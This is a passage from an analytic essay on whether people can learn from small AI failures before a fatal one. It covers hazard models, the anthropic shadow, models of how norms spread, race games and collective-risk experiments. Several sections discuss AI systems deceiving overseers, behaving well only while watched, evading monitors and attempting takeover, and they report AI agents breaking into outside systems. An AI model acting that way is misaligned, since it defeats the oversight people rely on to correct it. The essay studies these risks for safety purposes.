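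The number of developers also matters. If ten developers each have an independent 0.5% chance of causing a final failure, the chance that at least one causes it is about 4.9%. Ten developers may learn faster than one because they can compare results. But if one of them ignores a rule that makes the other nine safe, its hazard still doubles every cycle and soon exceeds the combined hazard all ten started with. In this model, long-run survival depends on the slowest learner rather than the average one.

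The model is too pessimistic if the dangerous period ends. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* (2026), an essay on the one-shot argument, Sam Marks describes a similar process in which each level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and preparation with weaker systems can reduce that chance. Marks expects a finite number of rounds, ending either in catastrophe or with AI systems that can handle the problem from then on. If there were five rounds, the people in the third row of the table would have a 48% chance of survival instead of none. They would still have to hand the problem to AI systems that deserved their trust.

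### What people can learn from a clean record

Experience might seem to be a way to estimate the hazard, but people learn surprisingly little about rare disasters from a run of successes. Suppose developers have released twenty powerful models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 5% chance of one, a clean record would still have been quite likely, at about 36%. Even if each release had carried a 14% chance, they would have had about a 5% chance of a clean record. At 95% confidence, then, twenty trials without failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%. After n clean trials, the upper limit is

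1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3 divided by n. It takes about 300 clean trials to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Bostrom noted in 2019 that no one had used an atomic bomb in war in the seventy-three years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If we treat each year as one trial, this record alone cannot rule out a 4% annual chance of nuclear attack, which would mean a 50% chance of an attack within seventeen years. Other evidence may justify a lower estimate.

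This calculation also assumes that the trials are alike, which is doubtful for AI. Nineteen of those twenty models may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever their developers did. If so, their safety record doesn't show that a more capable model would be safe.

Survivors may also underestimate the danger, an effect that Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in some period. About 500 have one, and on 50 of those somebody survives to study it. That leaves 550 planets with geologists, and only 50 of them, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Geologists who estimated the danger by counting eruptions would put it far below the true 50%, because nobody survives to count the eruptions on the other 450 planets.

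Critics deny that people should discount their record in this way. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the alleged bias does not exist. One reason to agree is that survival is evidence. A prisoner who survives a firing squad because every shot missed could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the shooters missed on purpose.

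The same reasoning works for the planets. Suppose the geologists want to know whether the eruption rate is 50% or 1%. About 500 of the 1,000 planets will have inhabitants and no past eruption if the rate is 50%, and about 990 will if it is 1%. Someone who lives on such a planet should therefore favour the lower rate by about two to one, as an ordinary reading of the record would suggest. Someone who takes their own survival for granted looks only at planets that still have inhabitants. About 91% of those have a clean record at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower, so a clean record is almost useless as evidence.

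This dispute matters less for AI than it might seem. Even if the critics are right, twenty trials without a failure only support the ordinary 14% upper limit on the chance of failure per trial, and only if the trials were alike.

### Failures that come first

Most of the replies to Yudkowsky concern the third premise. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he expects them to learn a great deal beforehand from experiments and failures. Carlsmith agrees that people can learn from failures that are not existential. For example, a developer who catches an AI system trying to take over could study what it did. In a comment that reappears in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Marks suggests that developers can expect such chances because AI systems may start to deceive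 people before they are good at it.

In the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher says he expects companies to give AI systems the work of an intern, then a junior employee, and later a manager, with longer tasks and more freedom at each stage. Failures would grow with the responsibilities. In cybersecurity, for instance, AI might first match one leading expert, then a leading team, and only later a powerful state. People would see what went wrong at one stage before they reached the next.

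He argues that for no warning to appear, a model would have to develop secret goals, care only about taking over the world, and identify so closely with future models that it waited for one of them to act. It would also have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He considers this possible but highly unlikely. He thinks that if catastrophe came, people would have had many chances to learn and missed them all.

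Early signs fit his expectation, since AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026 without causing an irreversible catastrophe. His argument is also consistent with Wildavsky's view that small trials reveal mistakes while they are still small. But warnings help only if people respond to them. Other participants in the discussion object that developers already see failures growing but fix each one separately without solving the underlying problem. A falling error rate can then look like progress even if the remaining errors are the dangerous ones. The researcher concedes that people might explain the failures away. Experiments on near misses test a related concern, whether people who narrowly escape a disaster become less careful.

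Companies could respond to every warning and still be unprepared. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes fictional scenarios in which companies test their AI systems and need some level of safety before they can sell them, but things still end badly. Commercial pressure is good at removing failures that customers notice, but less effective against a failure that appears only when a system has much more power than customers have given it so far.

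Fixing small failures can also remove warnings. Suppose a safeguard stops nine out of ten minor incidents but none of the rare serious ones. People would then see fewer incidents, and the first one to alarm them might come from a much stronger system. Developers should still fix minor faults, but they should also keep studying the failures that their safeguards prevent.

### Will the lessons carry over?

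Yudkowsky replies that survivable failures may not resemble the fatal one closely enough. He denies ever claiming that developers must solve alignment by pure theory. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) already acknowledged that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. He doubts that this information will be enough, because people can safely experiment only on systems that could not kill everyone if the experiment went wrong.

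He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. A person who returns the money might be honest, or might realise that ten dollars is not worth stealing. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example in material published with their book. A country wants to know whether Bob would be a safe dictator, so it first makes him the mock dictator of his town. Bob has good reason to behave while his neighbours are watching and can remove him.

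The researcher who expects many warnings objects that there would be a long series of Bobs, each with more real power than the last. This partly answers the comparison, because a mayor who takes bribes has revealed something that a mock dictator might have hidden. But a mayor who can't seize the country hasn't shown what he would do if he could.

A weak AI system might still give people a warning. One participant in the discussion suggests that a system with only a 10% chance of a successful takeover might try anyway if it expected a stronger system to replace it. But developers could not have tested their monitoring on a system with a 95% chance. They might have trained earlier systems until none showed any sign of plotting, but that could mean either that the systems had stopped plotting or that the monitoring had missed it.

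Yudkowsky draws on engineering and war to show how lessons can fail to carry over from one situation to another. NASA launched the Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve and built up in the feed lines during the flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned from earlier probes and tested equipment on the ground, but those tests could not fully reproduce eleven months in vacuum and near-weightlessness.

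Some of what France learned from the First World War made it confident about the wrong things. It prepared for another German invasion by building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that Yudkowsky thinks would easily have held in that war. French commanders expected the Ardennes forest to delay an attack long enough for them to move troops there, and they ignored war games suggesting that Germany might get through. In 1940 German forces came through the Ardennes quickly, and France fell.

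The loss of Viking 1, an American lander on Mars, shows how a mistake can destroy the means of correcting it. Engineers could fix the lander only by sending it new software by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to manage its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. A society could make a similar mistake if it let AI systems control the communications, courts or elections it normally uses to correct its errors.

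In Yudkowsky's view, having many AI systems does not remove the problem, because people would still get only one real test of whether law-abiding systems can stop a rogue one. Some people hope they would, much as Buterin hopes that widespread defences will limit an attacker. Yudkowsky's argument shows that decentralization doesn't guarantee a second chance, but not that the arrangement would fail. Several independent defences could still make the single attempt much safer.

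These examples make the third premise plausible, but they don't show how large the gap will be for AI. Yudkowsky chose them because they are cases where preparation failed. Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as a case where people got a complex task right the first time, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough for the lessons to carry over. Several participants in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay conclude that the two sides disagree about how much people can learn from weaker systems that will still be true of stronger ones. Marks thinks this depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones.

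Small failures are likely to resemble catastrophic ones more closely for some dangers than for others. If criminals use AI to break into a hospital's computers, engineers can study the attack and fix the vulnerability, and the fix will also stop a more capable attacker who tries the same method. A small outbreak can likewise show whether air filters stop a virus from spreading, and the filters will work the same way in a large one. Loss of control is harder to rehearse because an AI system may behave differently when it could succeed in taking control. Bad test results are then more informative than good ones. If a monitoring method misses deception by a weak model, developers have strong grounds not to trust it with a stronger one, but even if it catches every attempt, they still don't know whether a stronger model could evade it.

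Those who expect people to learn in time think the first potentially fatal failure will be a larger version of failures developers have already studied. Yudkowsky expects it to differ in many ways, and a single overlooked difference could make it fatal.

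## Mathematical models of how fast norms spread

Mathematical models of norms mostly describe the last part of the learning cycle, when other actors adopt a better safety rule that someone has already found. They leave out the time people need to notice a failure and understand it, so the waiting times below cover only part of L.

In the early 1990s, game theorists began to study how a population moves from one convention to another when nobody can order the switch. A convention is a norm that people follow mainly because they benefit from doing what others do.

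### Moving from a worse rule to a better one

Suppose AI developers can check their models with an old test or a new one. They benefit from using the same test, because they can then compare results and share auditors, and they benefit most if they all use the new one. When two developers deal with each other, each receives the amount shown:

| | Other developer uses old test | Other developer uses new test |
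|---|---|---|
| **Developer uses old test** | 2 | 0 |
| **Developer uses new test** | 0 | 3 |

If everyone uses the old test, a developer who switches alone gets 0 instead of 2. If everyone uses the new test, a developer who switches back alone gets 0 instead of 3. Both situations are Nash equilibria, meaning nobody can gain by changing alone. If a share p of the others use the new test, a developer does better by switching to it when 3p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above 40%. The better test can therefore fail to spread even though every developer would prefer that everyone used it.

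The models get around this by letting actors deviate. In each round, every actor usually chooses the best response to what the others did in the last round, but with a small probability does the opposite, either by mistake or as an experiment. Occasionally enough actors deviate at once to pass the 40% mark, and the rest then follow.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) analysed a process of this kind. Peyton Young published a similar model the same year, in which actors see only a sample of what others did recently. If deviations are rare, the population eventually spends almost all its time in one of the two conventions. With ten developers and the payoffs above, that convention is the new test, because it takes seven simultaneous deviations to leave it and only four to leave the old test.

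The favoured convention is the risk-dominant one, meaning the best choice for someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to do either thing, and it isn't always the better convention. Suppose a developer loses 2 if it uses the new test and its rival doesn't, because customers go to the faster rival. Switching is then the better choice only if more than 57% of the others have switched. The old test is now risk-dominant, and the population will tend to return to it even though everyone does better with the new one. Many AI safety rules probably have payoffs like these.

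### How long the switch takes

Go back to the original payoffs and suppose that each of ten developers has a 5% chance of deviating in any round. The chance that at least four deviate together is

P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 4 to 10

which is about 0.00103. The average wait is 1/P, or roughly 970 rounds. With twenty developers, eight have to deviate at once, and the wait grows to about 350,000 rounds. It grows this fast because a large population is very unlikely to stray far from its average behaviour by chance.

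This makes the long-run result a poor guide to what a large population will do in any realistic period. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, pointed out that when everyone in a large population interacts with everyone else, history largely determines what they do. He found that this need not hold when people interact only with a few neighbours.

If the same developers are arranged in a circle and each watches only its two neighbours, two adjacent developers trying the new test in the same round are enough for it to spread. Each sees one of its two neighbours using the test, which is above the 40% threshold, so both keep it. The developers on either side of the pair see the same proportion and join in the next round. A circle of ten has ten adjacent pairs, each with a 1 in 400 chance of trying the test together in a given round, so the first pair should appear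 after about 40 rounds on average. After that, the test gains two developers per round.

| Developers | Average wait if everyone watches everyone | Rough upper estimate for a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 970 rounds | 45 rounds |
| 20 | 350,000 rounds | 30 rounds |
| 50 | 9.6 trillion rounds | 30 rounds |

A larger circle is no slower, because the new test has more places to start.

The shape of the network therefore matters a great deal. Montanari and Saberi (*The Spread of Innovations in Social Networks*, 2010) found that new behaviour spreads much more slowly in well-connected networks with many long-distance links than in networks where people mostly deal with those nearby. The opposite is usually true of diseases, because a virus needs only one contact to reach a new city. People deciding whether to follow a convention look at how many of their contacts follow it. If everyone has contacts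 across the whole network, the first adopters are a small minority of each person's contacts.

Frontier developers are closer to the well-connected case because they all follow each other's releases, but there are few of them. In a group of five where everyone watches everyone, two developers trying the new test in the same round is enough to switch the group. If each has a 5% chance of trying it in any round, the average wait is about 44 rounds. Raising that chance to 10% cuts the wait to about 12 rounds, which supports the experimentalists' case for encouraging trials. Two of the five could also avoid the wait by agreeing to switch together. They would make up 40% of the group, more than the 25% at which committed minorities changed a group's convention in one laboratory experiment.

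### When a rule spreads quickly on any network

Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks*, found that a better rule spreads quickly in networks of any size and shape if the gain from adopting it is large enough and people deviate often enough. If people have at least a 5% chance of trying the new rule when nobody around them uses it, and its payoff is at least 150% higher than the old rule's, it spreads widely in fewer than 80 revision periods on average. A revision period is the time in which each person reconsiders their choice once on average.

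This result differs from the 9.6 trillion rounds above partly because people in this model are more likely to deviate when they lose less by doing so. Each early adopter slightly reduces what everyone else would lose by trying the new rule, so it can spread without many people happening to switch at once.

A simplified version shows how this works. Take a very large population in which everyone watches everyone and reconsiders once a round. Let x be the share using the new rule and g its extra payoff compared with the old one, so that g = 1.5 means 150% more. The share in the next round is

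1 / (1 + e^(−b((2 + g)x − 1)))

where b = 2.944 gives the first person a 5% chance of trying the rule. Nobody uses the new rule at the start. With g = 1.5, the share reaches 5% in the first round, then 8%, 11%, 14%, 18%, 25%, 41% and 78%, and 99% in the ninth. With g = 0.5, as in the payoff table, it rises to 5%, 7% and 8% and then stalls just below 10%.

In this example, a rule needs a gain of about 74% to spread. An insurer's discount that raised the gain from 70% to 80% would let a stalled rule eventually spread, but the same discount would do little for a rule already well above the threshold. A rule that delays a release to prevent a rare catastrophe probably falls below the threshold, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

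The 2014 bound was for networks in which every actor has the same number of neighbours. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound that holds for any network structure. This is useful for AI because nobody has a reliable map of which companies, regulators and insurers influence each other, and those relationships keep changing.

### From rounds to years

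A round is one occasion when an actor reconsiders its rule. The nine rounds in the example above therefore take a little over two years if companies review their safety rules quarterly, nine years if companies review them annually, and forty-five years if states reconsider their rules only at a treaty review conference every five years. Kreindler and Young's limit of 80 periods would take twenty years with quarterly reviews.

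Frequent AI model releases don't necessarily make the rounds shorter. If a company updates its model every week but reconsiders its safety rules once a year, a round lasts a year. Developers could shorten the rounds without a new law by agreeing to review their rules whenever one of them reports a serious incident.

The models also assume that nothing stops the process while the population waits. Suppose that each round on the old test carries a 1% chance of a final catastrophe, and that the new test removes it completely. If P is the chance of switching in a given round and h the chance of catastrophe, the chance that the switch comes first is

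P / (P + h − Ph)

This is about 70% for the group of five developers and about 9% for the group of ten, which has a much longer wait. Given unlimited time, the better rule would win in both groups.

### Models with a shared disaster

Another family of models, called collective-risk games, includes the danger itself. Each member of a group starts with some wealth and can give up part of it to prevent a disaster. If enough members contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is some probability, called the risk, that they all lose what they have left.

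People gain by contributing if their contribution is likely enough to decide whether their group succeeds. Suppose groups of five face a risk of disaster unless at least three members contribute 10% of their wealth. One person's contribution decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other four contribute. If a share x of the population contributes, the chance of this is 6x²(1 − x)², which is never more than 37.5%. A person can therefore gain by contributing only if the risk is above about 27%. Even if the risk is 90%, contributions die out when fewer than about 16% of people contribute at the start. Otherwise, the share of people who contribute settles near 84%.

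The same calculation gives a less encouraging result for larger groups. If twelve members out of twenty must contribute, one person's choice is decisive at most 18% of the time, and the risk has to exceed about 55% before contributing can be worthwhile. Using an evolutionary model, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco similarly found in 2011 that people were most likely to cooperate when they made decisions in small groups, under high risk and with strict requirements for success. They therefore favoured many local agreements over one meant to include everybody.

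Penalties can help when the risk alone is too weak a motive. *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* notes that punishing free riders can maintain a shared resource, at least temporarily, if the expected punishment outweighs the gain from exploiting it. But someone has to bear the burden of punishing, and people may leave that to others as well.

Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco compared local and global institutions for punishing free riders in a 2013 model of climate agreements. Some players contributed to an institution that fined free riders, either within their own group or across the whole population. Local institutions led to widespread cooperation, especially when people thought the risk was low, while a single global institution increased cooperation only slightly. A local institution is easier to start because it needs fewer supporters. If an institution needs support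 from a quarter of the people it covers, a group of four needs one supporter and a population of a hundred needs twenty-five.

This is probably the best formal support for Ostrom's view that many centres of decision can work better than one, but it depends on the assumption that a disaster harms only the group that failed to prevent it. In these evolutionary models, a population contains many groups. When one group suffers a disaster, its members do badly, others become less likely to copy them, and everyone starts the next game with new wealth. Cooperation spreads partly because some groups fail while others survive to learn from them. If a frontier developer permanently lost control of an AI system, all the groups could lose at once.

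Some later models remove parts of this assumption. In *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* (Chen and Perc, 2014), contributions affect how much wealth is available later. Players cooperate over the long run only if they preserve the common resources, but cooperation also breaks down if those resources become too abundant. In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (2018), losses can happen repeatedly, and players don't know in advance when. Waiting to see what others do works only if players know when they must act and can remove the danger completely. Otherwise those who contribute early do better. AI developers know neither when a dangerous capability will appear nor whether their safeguards will remove the danger, so this result favours acting early.

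Most models also keep the risk constant while behaviour changes, as *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out. AI capabilities could change during the rounds it takes people to agree on a response. A group might then reach its original target and still be unsafe because it now needs more protection.

### Races in which caution costs time

AI developers also compete to be first, which gives them a reason to skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a single race between n teams.

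Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner builds a safe AI with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other's success.

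If nobody knows anyone's capability, every team chooses the same s and has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if it would have won anyway, it has added d to the chance of disaster, which costs it d/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

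Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

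Less hostility makes the race safer in every row. More teams make it more dangerous, except when capability matters much more than skipping precautions and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

In the model, teams are always at least as safe when they know nothing about anyone's capability as when they know something. This result concerns information about who is ahead, whereas decentralized learning requires actors to share which safeguards fail. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a developer that reports a dangerous capability in its new AI system also tells its rivals how advanced the system is. Independent auditors could reduce this conflict by publishing the failed safeguards without the capability scores.

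The race happens only once, so the teams can't learn from a disaster or build up a norm over time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds learning. In its model, pairs of developers from a population of a hundred race through many steps towards a large prize and earn smaller amounts along the way. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some begin safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. Safety costs money, and unsafe developers work s times as fast but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Developers then tend to copy the strategies of those who did better.

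In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the earnings at each step. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones finish s times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of a setback. Both do better by being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s

A safe developer who meets an unsafe one loses the whole prize, however. Over one safe and one unsafe opponent, an unsafe developer therefore earns three times as much per unit of speed, before setbacks, as a safe one. Safety will tend to spread only if

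p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast, safety is better for them as a group above a risk of 33%, but tends to spread only above 78%. Between those values, developers who learn from experience and copy what works end up skipping precautions. With five teams in a race, the upper threshold rises to 94% because it is more likely that at least one team is unsafe and wins. Copying an opponent's unsafe behaviour doesn't help, since the opponent already has a decisive lead.

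Long races favour safety more than short ones. In Han and colleagues' most-used example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each step earns 4, so the prize far outweighs the earnings from a hundred steps but hardly matters if the race lasts a million. At a 60% risk of setback, unsafe developers dominate the short race and safe developers dominate the long one. Detection also becomes important. With a safety cost of 1 and no monitoring, always being safe has the advantage over never being safe only if the risk is above about 64%. If unsafe developers have a 50% chance at each step of being caught and losing that step's earnings, always being safe has the advantage at any level of risk.

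Han and colleagues conclude that regulation can do harm in some conditions, and that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But they measure social welfare by developers' average payoff. A 30% chance that a company loses its earnings may be acceptable if the company works much faster, but a 30% chance of a pandemic would not be. In another version of their model, a disaster also takes some or all of a safe opponent's earnings. The thresholds for the short race stay the same, but even in that version, other developers remain to copy the survivors.

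In this model, a race is short when the prize is close, but real developers have to guess how close it is. Han and colleagues suggest that talk about how soon someone will reach human-level AI could affect how developers behave. A company that wrongly believes it is a few steps from the prize has the same incentive to skip precautions as one that really is.

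## Laboratory experiments on shared risk, tipping points and rare disasters

Mathematical models start from assumptions about how people respond to danger and to each other. Researchers can test some of those assumptions by having people play similar games for real money.

### Paying to prevent a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 per player, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, players lost this money with a probability they knew from the start.

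Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target when the risk was 90%, one when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 study that repeated the 90% version, also emphasizes how many groups failed even when disaster was almost certain.

The failures at 10% are understandable because those groups made more money by failing. A player who gives €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. At 90%, cooperating paid five times as much as giving nothing, but half the groups still narrowly missed the target.

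This experiment is relevant to the condition that failures be survivable, because it shows what people do when they must act before any smaller failure has warned them. Even when told clearly that the risk was 90%, half the groups did not contribute enough to prevent the loss. AI developers have no such figure, and they disagree about the danger. Those who privately put the risk at 10% may behave like the groups told it was 10%, whatever the true risk is. In this game, however, prevention took half of everyone's money. A group gains from prevention whenever the risk is larger than the share of its wealth that prevention costs, so a 10% risk would justify a safeguard that cost 5%.

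*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that players of a similar game did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. The messages kept cooperative players from giving up when the fund fell behind, but had no effect on genuine free riders. That may be enough when other players can make up for a few missing contributions, but not when one careless developer could cause a disaster.

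### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much money would keep them safe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know this. They put 400 students at a German university in groups of ten and gave each one €11 to spend on poker chips. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15.

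Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that a computerised wheel would pick the number needed, between 100 and 200, after they had contributed. Before contributing, each player announced a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

Eight of the ten groups with a known threshold avoided the disaster. In each of the other two, a single player bought far fewer chips than promised. With an uncertain threshold, nine of the ten groups made the disaster certain, and the tenth reduced its probability only to 93%. Players facing an uncertain threshold had pledged slightly more on average than those who knew the threshold (15.8 chips against 14.7), but they then bought about half as many (77 per group against 151).

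When the threshold was 150, all ten groups avoided the disaster even though they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

The difference comes from how much one more chip benefits its buyer. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the last one costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment, for a net loss of €0.80. But the chip is worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 in total. The group therefore gains from every chip up to 200, but each player would rather someone else bought them.

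This explanation predicts a sudden change in behaviour at a particular level of uncertainty. Let W be the width of the range, X the loss, c the price of an expensive chip and b the payment each chip makes to its buyer. If everyone else does their share, a player gains by doing the same only if

W ≤ X / (c − b)

which is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with ranges on either side of that line.

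| Threshold | Value of one more expensive chip to its buyer | Groups out of ten that made themselves completely safe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 | 18% |

Each chip cost €1. The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the disaster, but no group facing the 140 to 160 range had any chance. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and are not an independent replication.

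These students had played five practice rounds, which developers facing an irreversible failure could not do. Each also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would leave with a loss. The experiments can't show whether real fear would make people more careful or less willing to trust their rivals.

### What an early warning can do

Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose once. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a ten-round game, so players could see who was contributing. They put 240 people at an Australian university in groups of six and gave each person $40. If a group missed its threshold, its members lost 90% of what they had left. To simulate scientists discovering roughly where the danger lies, they gave some groups a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed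 the range of possible thresholds.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average contribution per group | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Uncertainty lowered contributions by about 15%, less than in the one-shot games. The 42% arose partly because the threshold could have been very low, so even a small fund gave some protection. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the first 100 chips gave players no protection.

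The vague warning didn't help. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half, but with only ten groups of each kind, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning made themselves completely safe, which required $22 per member. Most groups seemed content to aim for about $120, the middle of the range, even though this left a 50% chance of disaster.

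Tests of dangerous capabilities are meant to give AI developers this kind of warning. The experiment suggests that developers may not act on a test unless it locates the danger quite precisely. Even if they notice the warning in time, they may do only enough to be safe if the threshold is in the middle of the estimated range, when they should prepare for the worst end.

### Are the thresholds for AI known?

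Developers' safety policies include capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. But the developers chose those thresholds themselves, and a model can cross one without anything terrible happening. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it could escape human control, or how much safety work would prevent that.

This uncertainty is deeper than in most of the games. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) points out that earlier experiments told players the probability of each possible threshold. AI developers have no agreed range of possible thresholds, let alone probabilities within it. The uncertainty is smaller for some cyberattacks, because engineers can watch a model try to break into a copy of a real network.

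Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the threshold experiments to AI and attributes the collapse of cooperation to doubt about what others will do. In Barrett and Dannenberg's explanation, however, players have a reason to hold back even if they are sure that everyone else will contribute. If doubt is the main problem, developers could do a lot of good by publishing their emergency plans in advance, for example in the public registry Mengesha proposes. If free-riding is the main problem, a developer could read its rivals' plans and still leave the expensive work to them. Penalties would then be needed, such as the trade restrictions Barrett and Dannenberg recommend for climate agreements.

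By their formula, if the loss had been €150 instead of €15, cooperation would also have been in each player's interest for any range up to about 158 chips wide, including the 100 to 200 range where it collapsed. This gives a reason for hope about AI, because a catastrophe could kill the people who run the developers, a far greater loss compared with the cost of a safety test. But they would have to believe this, and to think that their own test had a real chance of preventing the catastrophe.

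### Agreeing on a convention

People can agree on a shared rule much more easily when it doesn't require a sacrifice. In a 2015 experiment, *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli showed pairs of strangers online a picture of a face and asked each person to name it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't, then switched partners. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing. When anyone could be paired with anyone, the group settled on one name, whether it had 24, 48 or 96 people. When each player had only four fixed neighbours, different names survived in different parts of the network.

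That result is consistent with the models in which a rule spreads faster among neighbours, because those models concern a rule that is better than the old one. Here the names were equally good, so players had no reason to give up their own region's name for a neighbouring region's.

*Synchronising institutions and value systems* warns against generalising from such experiments, because researchers have used conventions as different as drawings, words and opinions. In its computer model, people's opinions did not converge without some influence from institutions. The face-naming game is probably most relevant to choices like a common format for incident reports, where developers care more about having one standard than about which one it is.

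Learning cycles also require people to replace rules. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Once each group had agreed on a name, the researchers added committed players, who were instructed to always use the same alternative name. In the five groups with less than 25% committed players, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with at least 25%, most ordinary players switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, one more committed player was enough to change the outcome.

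The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, so the tipping point in this game was probably between 21% and 25%. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to hold everywhere. In their theoretical model, the tipping point rises with the number of past encounters people remember.

A campaign can therefore look like a failure when it is close to success. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola points out that people whose campaign is just below the tipping point see little effect, can't tell how close they are, and often give up. Someone who judged an AI safety norm by its early growth could also give up on it too soon.

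The committed players, however, were working for the researchers and lost nothing when their names failed to match. Even if the developers that adopted an expensive safety rule early made up more than 25% of the industry, they would need enough money to wait for the others to adopt it.

These experiments are mainly evidence about whether the learning cycle can be short enough. Like the models, they cover only the last part of that cycle, but they show that strangers can adopt a convention within one online session when they can see immediately whether they have matched each other.

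Experienced people don't always pass on the conventions they learned. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, had pairs of people play a colour-matching game that they could solve by sharing a ranking of colours. Pairs who had more information took longer to settle on a convention. When an experienced player joined a beginner, the pair settled on a convention faster, but not on the ranking the experienced player had used.

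### Conventions among AI agents

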